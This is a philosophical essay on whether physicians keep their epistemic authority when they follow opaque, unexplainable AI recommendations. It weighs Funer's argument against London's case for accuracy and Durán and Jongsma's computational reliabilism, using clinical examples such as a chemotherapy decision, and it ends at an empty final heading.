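# Physicians' epistemic authority when AI recommendations cannot be explained

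## What makes a physician an authority, and what does an unexplained recommendation lack?

A person is an epistemic authority for someone else on a subject if she is better placed to know about it, he rightly recognises this, and she can help him know or understand it. Physicians are a standard example. A patient who cannot read a scan or judge a drug trial relies on a physician who can, and partly on her ability to explain why she recommends one option over another. Machine learning complicates this reliance because some software that finds patterns in large collections of medical data can suggest diagnoses and treatments accurately, yet nobody can trace how it gets from input to output. Philosophers call such software opaque, or a black box.

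The ethicist Florian Funer (2022), in *The Deception of Certainty*, argued that physicians who rely on opaque recommendations can lose some of their authority. He begins with an ordinary consultation in 2021, when people were deciding whether to take new Covid-19 vaccines amid news reports of extremely rare, sometimes fatal side effects, such as clots in the veins that drain the brain. A patient who has read these reports asks his physician what they mean for him. She starts with published figures on how likely the vaccine is to protect him, how likely he is not to respond to it, and how often people have ordinary reactions or serious complications. Some patients decide on that information, but others want to know how a rate measured in a large population applies to them. The physician can help them only if she explains how the figures came about and why she reached her judgement in this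 case.

Funer calls the distance between such figures and a single patient an "epistemic gap". Statistics sort people into categories and obscure outliers, and the patient may be an outlier. The physician narrows the gap with background knowledge. She might know which findings are out of date, or what the people who suffered a complication had in common and whether this patient resembles them. But physicians can tailor badly, and Funer's account is conceptual, with no data on how often such tailoring improves on the published figure.

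### Expertise and authority

In *Expertise*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2016) starts from an expert's ability to help others, especially laypeople, solve problems or carry out tasks in a domain that they could not manage alone. She can do this by imparting her knowledge or skill. On one of his accounts, this ability rests on having more true beliefs about the domain than most people, fewer false ones, and a very substantial number of true ones in absolute terms. The last condition rules out someone who merely knows a handful of facts that nobody else knows.

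A count of true beliefs leaves out most of what the vaccination physician does. In earlier work that Funer quotes, Goldman held that expertise includes the ability to use stored information to answer new questions correctly. Each patient poses a new question in this sense, because no textbook describes that particular patient.

Authority is a relation between two people. According to Christoph Jäger's *Epistemic Authority* (2022), A is an epistemic authority for S in a domain, at a given time and with respect to an epistemic good such as knowledge, if and only if two conditions hold. S must correctly believe that A can and will help S reach S's goals concerning that good in that domain, and A must be able to do so because she is in a substantially better position there than S.

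"Truly believes" means that the patient believes the physician is better placed and that this belief is true. A charlatan with devoted followers fails the second condition, while a fine diagnostician whom the patient takes for a quack fails the first.

The definition specifies a domain because a virologist has no special standing on plumbing, and a time because people can lose their competence. Jäger borrows an example from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in which a doctor who has always given sane advice suddenly tells a patient to take 4,000 pills a day. The patient should then stop treating the doctor as an authority. The word "substantially" excludes narrow margins, so someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Jäger adds that too wide a gap also causes trouble, because an expert's vocabulary and background knowledge can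 leave a layperson unable to benefit from the expert's advice.

The variable G matters most for AI. One person may be well placed to pass on knowledge and another to pass on understanding. Similarly, an accurate system could help a physician reach a true belief about a tumour without improving her understanding of it. Jäger does not discuss medical software, but he notes that people also credit instruments and theories with authority. He considers the authority of persons arguably more fundamental, since persons produce the instruments.

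Jäger's definition of authority requires helping others, which expertise does not if it is only a matter of true beliefs. On these definitions, a leading cardiologist who cannot or will not explain anything to her patients is an expert but not an authority for them. Conversely, most parents are authorities on elementary algebra for their young children without knowing more algebra than other adults. Goldman's first definition of expertise is closer to this notion of authority because it includes helping laypeople. *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople can identify them, rejects Goldman's definition because some experts cannot teach at all, and Goldman himself grants in a note that teaching is arguably a separate skill.

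This leaves open how far a patient should defer. Jäger criticises preemption, the view that an authority's verdict should replace your own reasons on a question. If he is right, the patient's own reasons still count during the consultation.

### Why a correct answer may not be enough

A physician advises patients as well as informing them, and advice depends on what the patient values. In *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (1992), Emanuel and Emanuel described four ideals of the consultation and applied each to the same case. A 43-year-old woman has a 3.5 cm breast tumour that has not spread to her lymph nodes. She has recently divorced and gone back to work. According to the evidence at the time, removing the lump and giving radiation led to the same survival as removing the breast, but the benefit of chemotherapy for patients like her was disputed.

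A paternalistic physician assumes that she and the patient agree on what is best, arranges radiation and urges chemotherapy. An informative physician gives the patient the survival and recurrence figures for each option and leaves the choice to the patient. An interpretive physician helps the patient work out what she wants, and concludes that radiation without chemotherapy fits the patient's life. A deliberative physician discusses both the facts and the values at stake with the patient before they decide, and says what she thinks the patient should do. She recommends radiation and joining a chemotherapy trial, explaining that leading specialists set the trial's schedule of care, that nobody yet knows which treatment is best, and that the results will help later patients. She also discloses that she has no part in the trial.

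Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model, mainly because of how they understand autonomy. People often do not know what they want, and they can examine and revise their wishes, usually in conversation with someone else. The physician may try to persuade the patient but must not coerce them. They quote Plato's contrast between the physician to slaves, who issues orders "with an air of infallible knowledge", and the physician to free people, who discusses the illness and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees.

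To persuade a patient, a physician needs reasons as well as correct answers, because the patient must have something to weigh and possibly reject. Under the informative model, by contrast, a reliable figure would be most of what the patient wanted from her. Treatment advice also mixes facts with values. Whether "have chemotherapy" is good advice depends on how many months of illness a small gain in survival is worth. A patient who cannot find out what the advice assumes about that trade-off has no basis for disagreeing with it.

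Emanuel and Emanuel themselves set out several objections to the model: physicians have no privileged knowledge of how health ranks against other values, a patient's care would come to depend on her physician's values, and patients visit physicians for treatment rather than moral discussion. Persuasion can also slide into the paternalism it was meant to replace. The Council of Europe's *Theoretical framework of the doctor-patient relationship* adds that a physician who argues for particular values appears to conflict with the Oviedo Convention, a European treaty on human rights and medicine. The Convention requires informed consent, which, according to its explanatory report, should rest on objective information and be free of pressure from anyone. Emanuel and Emanuel also accept the paternalistic model in emergencies and the informative model for a single visit to a walk-in centre, so on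 their account the need for discussion varies with the situation.

Funer builds on the deliberative model. He argues that expertise enables a physician to give advice, but that giving it is legitimate only if the patient could examine her reasoning. Not every patient wants to do so, but for Funer it is enough that the physician could answer if asked. Readers who prefer the informative model need not accept that legitimacy depends on reasoning the patient could examine, and much of the later disagreement about opaque systems stems from this premise.

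### What the physician cannot inspect

The idea of opacity came into philosophy through work on computer simulation. As *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts, Paul Humphreys described computations with more relevant steps than a human can follow. The implications for a physician depend on the kind of system she uses.

An image classifier assigns labels to pictures. *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (2025) gives the example of one that helps radiologists detect lung abnormalities on chest X-rays. The physician sees the X-ray and an output, such as "nodule, 87%". A deep neural network produces that output, and Funer (2022), in *Accuracy and Interpretability*, describes such a network as layers of simple mathematical operations. Each layer works on the results of the one before it, forming increasingly abstract representations of the image. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers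 that set how strongly each result counts, until the outputs fit the training examples. The physician can study the X-ray herself, but she cannot inspect which features produced the 87%, so she cannot tell whether the network responded to a shadow in the lung or to an irrelevant mark left by the scanner.

A numerical risk score can be fully transparent. If a stroke score adds two points for an earlier stroke and one for diabetes, the physician can redo the sum and show the patient where his risk comes from. Such a model is called interpretable because it is simple enough for a person to follow how it reached its output. Other scores come from models that combine hundreds of entries in a patient's record. A random forest, for example, pools the results of many decision trees, and a person could read any one tree but not keep track of all of them together. *In defence of post-hoc explanations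 in medical AI* (2025) counts random forests among the black boxes, alongside deep networks. With such a model, the physician sees "23% risk" and perhaps a list of inputs, but she cannot see how those inputs produced that figure for this patient.

If a physician describes a patient with a fever and a new heart murmur, a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text, may suggest an infection of the heart's lining and give fluent reasons. She can check the reasons against what she knows and ask follow-up questions, but she cannot see whether the reasons played any part in producing the suggestion, since they come from the same opaque process. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal what caused a particular output.

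Funer's account therefore needs amending for LLMs. He wrote in 2022 that opaque outputs give no way to inquire into their justification. A physician can ask an LLM to justify its recommendation and get an answer, but she cannot be sure that the answer describes how the recommendation arose. If she checks the reasons and they hold up, she can still adopt them as her own, whatever produced them.

The LLM's paragraph is a post hoc explanation, an account that is produced after an output and may not reflect how that output arose. A heat map marking the regions of an X-ray that most influenced the result is also a post hoc explanation. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) produces another kind by altering the input many times, recording how the black box's output changes, and fitting a simpler model to those changes.

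Complexity is only one cause of opacity. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a chapter on medical AI, adopts Jenna Burrell's distinction between opacity caused by intentional concealment, by technical illiteracy, and by a mismatch between the mathematics of machine learning and human reasoning. If a company keeps the formula of a risk score as a trade secret, even a simple points score is opaque to the physician who uses it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites Frank Pasquale's work on financial and search algorithms, whose operators chose to conceal how they worked. A physician without training in statistics may also fail to understand a model that an engineer could explain to her. Disclosure would remove the secrecy, and training or an engineer's explanation would help the physician understand the model.

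Neither remedy works for opacity that comes from complexity. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026), which is mostly about military uses, points out that people competent to understand a machine in principle may be unable to do so in practice, because it has too many connections and weights to examine. Training adds another difficulty because, according to *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, tiny changes in the training data, even in their order, can affect what a system learns. The three causes often occur together in a commercial product. Funer worries mainly about complexity, because there even a willing manufacturer could not supply the missing reasons.

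### What a track record tells her

People can still measure how often an opaque system is right. Accuracy is the share of cases it gets right in a tested population. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears.

These figures can differ sharply. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a certain cancer. A system that flags 45 of the 50 and clears 855 of the other 950 has a sensitivity, specificity and accuracy of 90%. A worthless program that returns "no cancer" for everybody is right about 950 patients, so it has an accuracy of 95% but a sensitivity of zero. How much a positive result should raise the physician's confidence also depends on how common the disease is among her patients.

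All these measures describe groups, as the published vaccine risks did. A physician who knows that a system misses five cancers in 50 does not know whether it has missed a cancer in her patient. She could ask who had suffered complications from the vaccine and why, and judge whether her patient was like them. She can find out who was in an opaque system's test population and examine the patient herself, but she cannot learn what in his scan or record led to the output. She therefore has less information for judging whether he is an exception, and less to tell him if he asks.

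## How can an unexplained recommendation weaken a physician's authority?

A physician who has less to tell her patient also has, according to Funer (2022), a weaker claim to advise him. His argument runs through several parts of *The Deception of Certainty*, and it is easiest to examine as a list of steps:

1. A physician's expertise enables her to advise a patient.
2. If patients are to make informed or autonomous decisions, her advice is legitimate only when the patient could question her reasons for it.
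3. She can give reasons for a recommendation only if she can fit it into what she already knows.
4. An opaque output does not come with its reasons, so she cannot fit it in.
5. If she adopts the output anyway, she can neither defend it to the patient nor take responsibility for it.
6. She therefore loses her epistemic authority on the question that the output was meant to answer.

The third step requires the physician to see how a network's result bears on her other beliefs about her patient, but she need not follow the network's calculations. In a footnote, Funer defines interpretable information as information that a person can integrate into her existing knowledge.

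The fifth step relies on a view of responsibility that Funer shares with Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology. On this view, a responsible person knows what she is doing and can answer for it to the people it affects. Funer adds that a physician who takes professional responsibility for a claim must at least be convinced of it as an expert.

### A worked case

Suppose a watchmaker has had a bowel tumour removed, and the cancer had spread to two nearby lymph nodes. His oncologist favours six months of chemotherapy. She can tell him that in trials, patients with affected nodes relapsed less often if they were treated, and that he is fit enough to tolerate the drugs. One of the drugs can permanently numb the fingers, so they discuss whether he could do without it. Her expertise enables her to say all this (step 1), and he can question any of it (step 2), for instance by asking whether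 the trials included people his age.

Her hospital also uses an opaque system that learned from the records of earlier patients. In a test on 2,000 people, it correctly predicted, in 91% of cases, whether the cancer would return. It estimates the watchmaker's risk of relapse without treatment at 8% and recommends against chemotherapy.

The oncologist tries to fit this result with what she knows (step 3). Affected nodes normally raise the risk, so something else in his record must have outweighed them. His blood results may contain a pattern that goes with slow-growing tumours. Or he may have attended a clinic whose patients rarely appear to relapse because it loses touch with those who do. Only the blood pattern would be a good reason to spare him the drugs, but she cannot find out which explanation is right (step 4).

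If she now advises him to skip chemotherapy and he asks why, she can repeat the 8% and the 91%. She cannot say what about him makes treatment unnecessary, and she is not convinced that it is, so by Funer's standard she can neither defend the advice nor answer for it (step 5). On this question she is relaying the software's recommendation, which anyone with access to the software could do (step 6).

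Like other treatment advice, the recommendation also contains a value judgement about how much risk justifies chemotherapy. Either someone chose that threshold or the system learned it from past treatment decisions, and the oncologist's screen does not show it. Funer argues that choices of treatment goals and relevant parameters carry moral weight, and that patient and physician cannot properly evaluate a recommendation without seeing those choices. The oncologist can partly remedy this by setting the recommendation aside, keeping the 8%, and asking the watchmaker what an 8% risk means to him, but she would still be unable to explain the figure.

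### The deception of certainty

The "deception" in Funer's title refers to inferring certainty about one person from a high accuracy figure. Funer calls this inference a fallacy because the figure rests on simplifications of "an intrinsically uncertain and ambiguous medical reality".

The simplification begins with the data, because people must record thousands of patients in the same format to train a system on them. A pathologist who hesitated over a lymph node still has to enter it as affected or clear, so the record omits her hesitation. There may be no field for the watchmaker's job. If the developers then test the system on records of the same kind, a high score shows that it predicts well from simplified records, but those records may still omit something that matters about the watchmaker.

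People can get this false impression even if the developers reported their test honestly and the oncologist repeated the figure correctly. It arises when they treat the figure as a substitute for reasons, because they then have no way to notice what the data left out.

This part of the argument needs some qualification, because an accuracy of 91% implies an error rate of 9%, and a physician who reads it properly has not been misled. Clinical trials also simplify patients, but as with the vaccine figures, a physician knows roughly what they left out and can allow for it. Funer offers no data on whether physicians become too certain when they see a high figure.

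Designers can also build systems that show how uncertain their recommendations are. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) surveyed clinicians about AI agents that prescribe drugs. Clinicians preferred to see competing options with confidence scores when the uncertainty was due to chance, but when it was due to missing knowledge, they preferred that the agent show only the clinical data and recommend nothing. The second preference fits Funer's worry, since withholding the recommendation leaves the physician to reason from facts she can interpret.

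### Reasons against a track record

Funer's hardest case is a disagreement between physician and system, and he takes much of it from Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens (2020). They treated such cases as peer disagreement, in which two equally competent parties reach different conclusions about a question in their field. They imagined a clinician who is 80% confident that a patient has one skin disease, while an algorithm is about as confident that he has another. Should she wake her superior for another opinion, or would the superior be right to be annoyed, since the algorithm supplied a clear diagnosis?

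When a clinician and an algorithm disagree, comparing their confidence levels does not show which is right. A clinician's sense of being 80% sure may differ from an algorithm's computed 80%, and many deep neural networks are overconfident. Grote and Berens concluded that the clinician can do very little on epistemic grounds to resolve the disagreement.

She may still feel pressure to defer. Funer notes that Grote and Berens considered deference almost compelling for a novice, because the algorithm has learned from the judgements of many experts. They also pointed out that she can cite the algorithm in her defence if she defers, whereas people may accuse her of ignoring evidence if she stands by her own diagnosis and turns out to be wrong. She might therefore defer to protect herself, even when her own reasons are good.

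Grote and Berens had already argued that this uncertainty threatens the clinician's epistemic authority. They mainly asked whether she has good grounds to defer to the AI, though they also discussed patients' consent. Funer focuses on the consultation and asks what entitles the clinician to advise the patient once she has deferred.

Suppose the watchmaker's oncologist rechecks the pathology report and still favours chemotherapy. Funer counts the recheck as a benefit, since it might have exposed a mistake. The oncologist must now decide whether to keep, adjust or abandon her view. If a colleague had advised against treatment, she could have asked him why. She would have changed her mind if he had told her that the laboratory had mixed up two samples, but not if he had cited an outdated trial. With the opaque system, she can only weigh her reasons against its success rate, which Funer calls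 an "epistemic stalemate".

Funer considers two ways of dealing with this. In the first, the physician stays in charge and uses the system as support. She cannot verify or refute its output, so she has to decide without weighing its reasons. In the second, the system becomes a third party in the consultation, with its own standing. The oncologist presents both recommendations and the watchmaker chooses, which relieves her of responsibility for something she cannot explain. But he has even less basis for choosing than she has, and he is ill, so Funer doubts that anyone should hand him an unanswerable question.

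Clinicians appear to share some of this reluctance. When asked to divide liability for AI prescribing among five parties, the clinicians in *The Clinician's Veto* assigned patients the smallest share throughout, even though the patients had consented. Who should bear the blame is a different question from who can settle a disagreement, but the result suggests that clinicians do not think a patient's agreement resolves the problem.

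"Stalemate" may be too strong a word for some cases. If the hospital had recorded whether its oncologists or the system proved right in earlier disagreements, the watchmaker's oncologist could compare their track records, though she still couldn't say what about her patient had led to the system's recommendation.

### A duty to follow the better system

The fifth step applies only if the physician adopts the output, so she could keep her authority by ignoring the system. In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that she may not be free to do so. They assume that AI systems will eventually surpass practitioners in accuracy, reliability and knowledge within particular areas of medicine. A general practitioner who is unsure about a scan should adopt an expert's reading because the expert is better at reading scans. If a system is better than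 the expert in all the same respects, the expert should adopt the system's reading for the same reason.

The duty holds only if other things are equal. Bjerring and Busch mention that a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care might override it, as might practical know-how that nobody can encode in software. The duty also depends heavily on their main assumption. They cite a system for reading retinal scans with an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists in the study, but note that the gap narrowed considerably when the clinicians also had the patient's history and notes. The watchmaker's oncologist has spoken to and examined him, so her duty to defer is weaker than that of someone who has only the system's data. Bjerring and Busch reply by stipulating that future systems will have more information than any expert.

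Bjerring and Busch then ask how such a duty would affect patient-centred medicine, which they describe through two ideals. The first is to treat patients as people with their own values. Black boxes need not threaten this, because a physician and patient who dislike a recommendation can look for an alternative. The second is to treat patients as equal partners in decisions, and here they see a conflict, because partnership requires shared information and explanation.

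They illustrate it with an imaginary patient called Mary. A network that has learned from millions of records puts her risk of an aggressive breast cancer at 92%. It relies on hundreds of variables in combinations that no researcher can explain. Her physician accepts the estimate because the network is more accurate than any human expert, but when she asks why her risk is so high, he can only cite its reliability. In a second version, the network ranks the removal of both breasts far above chemotherapy and hormone treatment. The physician can describe each treatment's side effects, but if Mary strongly prefers hormone treatment, she will want to know why the network ranked it so low, and he cannot explain that.

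According to Bjerring and Busch, Mary and her physician are in the same position towards the network because both have excellent grounds for trusting it and neither can explain its verdict. If Mary knows that her physician always follows the network, she will tend to regard it as the expert. Their shared position supports Funer's sixth step, because Jäger's definition requires an authority to be substantially better placed than the person they help. A physician may still be better at judging whether the network is reliable, but has no advantage in explaining what it found.

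Funer cites Bjerring and Busch among those who want users to understand why an algorithm reaches its result, and also to support his claim that medical reality is ambiguous. He does not adopt their view that physicians have a duty to defer. The two arguments are still compatible, because Bjerring and Busch give a reason for adopting an output and Funer describes the drawbacks of doing so. Bjerring and Busch leave open whether medicine should give up some accuracy or some of its patient-centred ideals.

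### How much authority does she lose?

Funer's wording varies on how much authority the physician loses. When he discusses the stalemate, she loses it about one particular proposition, but in his conclusion he writes more broadly that opaque outputs can remove her authority in clinical decision-making.

The narrower claim is easier to defend because Jäger's definition ties authority to a domain. The oncologist who defers about chemotherapy still knows how the drugs affect nerves, what a relapse would involve and how often the watchmaker should return for scans, and she can help him think about his work. If the system agrees with her, she also keeps her authority about chemotherapy, because she can defend the advice with her own reasons. The argument applies when she abandons her reasons to follow the output or had none to begin with. Funer calls disagreement a worst case and admits that its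 frequency is uncertain.

A physician's loss of authority could spread in two ways. Much of her other advice depends on the likelihood of relapse, so if she cannot explain that figure, she cannot fully explain the advice. A hospital might also use opaque systems for diagnosis, prognosis and treatment, leaving her few medical questions to answer from her own knowledge.

*Physicians' required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, found that most authors it covered expect physicians to keep their epistemic authority and responsibility even if they delegate many tasks to AI. This is a tally of published opinions and does not measure what happens in consultations, but it does show that Funer's broader conclusion is a minority view among these authors.

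### Can she defend her reliance without explaining the output?

The fifth step is the claim that an unexplained output is indefensible. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* supports Funer here, arguing that proper care requires physicians to be able to explain diagnoses and treatment recommendations. It objects to what it calls "straightforward" use, in which a physician applies a black box without understanding the reasons for its decision.

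Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, take the opposite side after reviewing 34 publications with divided views. They argue that a clinician can appraise how developers built and tested a black box much as she would appraise a treatment trial. If her patient differs too much from the people in the training data, she has a reason to distrust the result, even without an explanation of the output. They add that an explanation would not guarantee a correct answer, because a wrong output can come with a plausible rationale. Anne Gerdes similarly argues in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare* that rigorous validation, combined with further measures, can provide the kind of explainability that patients' and physicians' autonomy requires.

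The watchmaker's oncologist could therefore tell him that the test included 300 patients with two affected nodes, that the system predicted their relapses better than her colleagues did, and that an independent hospital obtained similar results. He could question each of these claims. They are reasons to rely on the system, but they don't explain why his own risk is low.

Whether this is enough depends on how much the second step requires. Funer accepts that laypeople cannot follow the details of medical reasoning, but says they should at least be able to check it against general criteria such as evidence and consistency. The watchmaker can check the oncologist's reliance on the system against the same criteria. Funer answers the objection that most patients cannot judge expertise at all by saying that they could still consult someone with more expertise. A patient can also ask about a validation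 study or take it to another specialist. Step 5 therefore seems too strong. The oncologist can defend her decision to rely on the system, but she is poorly equipped to defend applying it to a patient who may be an exception.

Funer might answer that a defence of reliance is not enough to justify trust. Following the philosopher Arnon Keren, he says that to trust someone is to treat her word as a preemptive reason, one that replaces your own reasons. He adds that only beings who respond to reasons can provide such a reason. If the watchmaker mentions a symptom that nobody recorded, the oncologist can reconsider, but a system with no input for that symptom will return the same 8%. This difference gives the oncologist a reason to stay involved, but not a reason to ignore the output. Preemption also fits poorly with the deliberative model on which Funer builds.

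Responsibility is open to a similar challenge. A physician can answer for her decision to use a well-tested system, just as she answers for her choice of laboratory. *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) instead proposes treating the physician and the AI together as the professional who bears clinical responsibility. That might help a court, but the watchmaker would still put his question to the physician.

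Clinicians' judgements partly support Funer. In *The Clinician's Veto*, clinicians generally assigned more responsibility to organisations than to individuals, except when the AI agent referred a case to a clinician. When that clinician then agreed with the agent, respondents held her slightly less responsible if the agent had expressed high confidence than if it had expressed low confidence (mean difference 0.16). *The Clinician's Veto* interprets this as a sign that clinicians accept more responsibility when they can see the uncertainty and exercise real judgement. But respondents still assigned her some responsibility in both cases, so they do not seem to share Funer's view that she cannot bear any.

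### Would a blood test fail the same test?

Physicians rely every day on laboratory tests whose chemistry they could not explain. The argument that unexplained AI recommendations weaken physicians' authority is too broad if it implies that these tests weaken it too. Bjerring and Busch consider a practitioner who uses a new blood test because it is more reliable than the old one, without knowing how it works. They reply that somebody, such as a researcher or a laboratory specialist, understands the test and could explain it if necessary, whereas nobody can do this for a black box.

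That reply helps less than it seems to, because having a specialist elsewhere does not enable this physician to answer this patient today. Funer's definition of interpretable information suggests a better reply. A physician who sees a low haemoglobin value knows what the laboratory measured, what commonly causes a low value and which other findings should accompany it. She can fit the result into what she knows without understanding the machine, but she cannot do this with "no chemotherapy recommended". On this reading, the effect on her authority depends on the type of output as well as the opacity of the system. An opaque program that measured the size of a tumour would do little harm to her authority, since she could compare its measurement with the scan.

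Drugs with unknown mechanisms are a harder case, and the ethicist Alex London uses them to defend relying on accuracy without explanation. Bjerring and Busch respond that a physician who prescribes such a drug can at least tell the patient who took part in the trials and what the researchers measured. Blackman and Veerapen's argument implies that she can often say the same about a black box. Still, a critic they quote points out that a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which factors she weighed in choosing it for this patient, but not which factors an opaque system used. A network might combine education, coffee consumption, hair colour and holidays in Italy, to use Bjerring and Busch's example, and a patient would learn nothing useful from a list of these.

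### What Funer leaves open

Funer says that a change in the physician's role is not a sufficient reason to keep opaque systems out of healthcare. Like clinical guidelines now, these systems could support decisions that are "medical in the narrow sense", meaning decisions that need little justification in terms of a patient's values. The physician would then add what the data left out. Funer asks for more insight into the system as decisions become more serious, so the watchmaker's chemotherapy would probably call for an interpretable model, while the order in which a radiologist reads the morning's scans might not.

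## Is proven accuracy enough to justify following a recommendation?

Funer asks for more insight into a system as decisions become more serious. Alex London, by contrast, had argued in 2019 that a system's performance in careful tests matters most, and that a general demand for explanations could harm patients.

### London's case for accuracy

People have long expected experts to explain their work. Structural engineers can usually do so because the relevant causes are comparatively well understood. An engineer knows what loads a bridge must bear and how strong its materials are, so she can tell a client which parts of the design he may change. London argues that medicine is far from this position. Physicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

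Treatments with plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because the people taking the supplements developed cancer and died more often than the control group.

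London adds that physicians' own judgement is often opaque. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in the trials, the physician adjusts the treatment from experience. She may be unable to say what she based the adjustment on, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. Software has the advantage that people can run it on thousands of cases, count its errors and improve it.

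London concludes that when causal knowledge is limited, trust has to be based on testing. Suppose two programs raise the same number of false alarms, but a transparent one finds 85 of 100 cancers and an opaque one finds 92. A hospital that chooses the transparent program misses seven more cancers, and London would ask what patients gain in return. If there is no good answer, he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice".

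London's opponents often cite a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk. Using the score to decide who could safely go home would have endangered them. Rich Caruana and colleagues therefore preferred a less accurate but transparent model in which they could correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the opaque model was right about who dies under usual care, and that the mistake would be to use this prediction to decide who needs care. He would restrict every system to the exact task it was tested on. Still, someone has to notice when the task has changed, and a visible weight for asthma makes that easier.

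London's own conditions are demanding. He wants regulators to specify what a system may be used for, as they do for drugs. Developers should test it on data from varied settings and find out where it stops being accurate. He does not consider a high score on stored records sufficient, so before hospitals adopt the system, researchers should compare it with standard care in trials that measure clinically important outcomes. Audits should continue after adoption.

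London's argument about lost accuracy also assumes that transparent models are less accurate. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, cite recent work in which interpretable or causal models performed as well as the best available systems and revealed hidden flaws in opaque ones. Where that is true, a hospital loses no accuracy by choosing the interpretable model, and London's objection does not apply.

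### Computational reliabilism

London explains why medicine can often do without explanations, but he does not develop a general theory of when an opaque output justifies a belief. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer such a theory, computational reliabilism, which holds that evidence of an opaque system's reliability can justify believing its output. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses for different cancers. If dose-AI is reliable, in that it gives trustworthy results most of the time, medical staff are justified in believing that the dose it gives for a patient is right.

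Durán developed the view with Formanek for computer simulations. Their formal statement compares two probabilities. If T means that the next set of results is trustworthy, then:

P(T | the system is reliable) > P(T | an unreliable process produced the earlier results by luck)

Suppose two programs have each chosen the right dose for 20 patients, but one of them was guessing. Only the other program's success is a reason to expect its next dose to be right. The inequality does not specify how reliable a system must be. A program that was right 70% of the time could satisfy it, but nobody should use that program to dose chemotherapy. The required reliability has to depend on what an error would do to the patient.

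The two programs' records look identical, so staff need other signs of reliability. Durán and Formanek list four:

- Verification and validation: developers compare the system's answers with known solutions (verification) and with experimental data (validation).
- Robustness analysis: researchers check whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact of how they built it.
- A history of implementations: people look at how well the methods for designing, coding and running such systems have worked before, including the failures.
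- Expert knowledge: specialists evaluate the system and its results.

Pharmacists could test dose-AI on cases with a known correct dose and check whether a tiny change in a patient's recorded weight makes the recommended dose jump. They could also look at how similar programs have performed and ask oncologists whether the doses make sense.

Durán and Jongsma give expert knowledge the most attention, partly because a system's reliability can vary between hospitals. Their example is Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. But expert knowledge is least useful as an indicator of reliability where an opaque system has most to offer. If oncologists can judge a dose only by comparing it with the one they would have chosen, they cannot confirm that the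 system is right when it outperforms them. They then have to rely more on the other indicators.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that transparency tools solve the problem, because a program meant to show how a black box works is itself an algorithm that people cannot fully inspect. Its users need a reason to trust that program too. This is a good objection to relying on post hoc explanations such as heat maps. It is weaker against a simple points score, because the physician can follow the model's own calculation.

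*We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021), a commentary on Durán and Jongsma's paper, points out an apparent inconsistency. Durán and Jongsma say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. Their position is more coherent if transparency is treated as one more indicator of reliability, useful where it is available.

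### From a justified belief to a justified action

Véliz and colleagues also stress that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. A reliable system's diagnosis may justify a clinician's belief that a patient has cancer, but it does not yet justify giving him chemotherapy. Durán and Jongsma agree, and they describe a system that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in premature babies. Physicians who accept its prediction can still disagree about the safest response. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never become ill.

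The objection therefore does not undermine computational reliabilism as a theory of belief, but it limits what a physician can infer from a system's reliability. If the system predicts an infection, she can accept the prediction and discuss with the parents what to do. If it recommends antibiotics, the recommendation already reflects a trade-off between risks, and neither she nor the parents can see how it was made. According to Véliz and colleagues, even a diagnostic system may contain an assumption about what counts as a healthy or normal body.

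Funer makes a similar point against London. He largely accepts that physicians lack causal insight into many treatments, but he thinks London's argument fits only a narrow idea of medical knowledge. His examples include continuing life support, starting a long treatment that severely restricts a patient's life, and judging whether someone is capable of consent. In such cases, the options can differ in their aims as well as their chances of success, and an accuracy figure does not show whether the patient shares those aims.

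Durán and Jongsma reply that patients lose autonomy because they lack choices, not because the algorithm is opaque. A system could rank several suitable treatments, and either the system or the physician could add the risks and side effects of each. The physician would then need to explain what each treatment means for the patient, but not the algorithm itself.

This reply answers much of the objection, but a ranking still depends on the goal used to order it. If the designers ranked treatments by expected survival, a patient who cares more about avoiding pain may want to reorder the list, but he can do so only if someone tells him what the ranking is based on. Developers can disclose this even when nobody can follow the system's calculations. Disclosure is harder if the system learned to imitate past treatment decisions, because then no one chose the goal. If a system predicted survival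 and pain separately, the physician and patient could decide how much weight to give each.

Other decisions call for more openness. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, disputes about withdrawing treatment often arise because physicians were not open about what they expected, or about whether they were withdrawing it because it was futile or to ration it. Opaque systems may be poorly suited to such decisions, although the paper considers the reply that better predictions could offset this drawback. *“Just” accuracy?* accepts London's description of medicine's incomplete knowledge but argues that fairness requires explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. Aspirin and lithium offer little guidance here, because a patient can refuse lithium, whereas one who loses an intensive care bed to someone else may want to know the rule used to choose between them.

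### Questioning a physician

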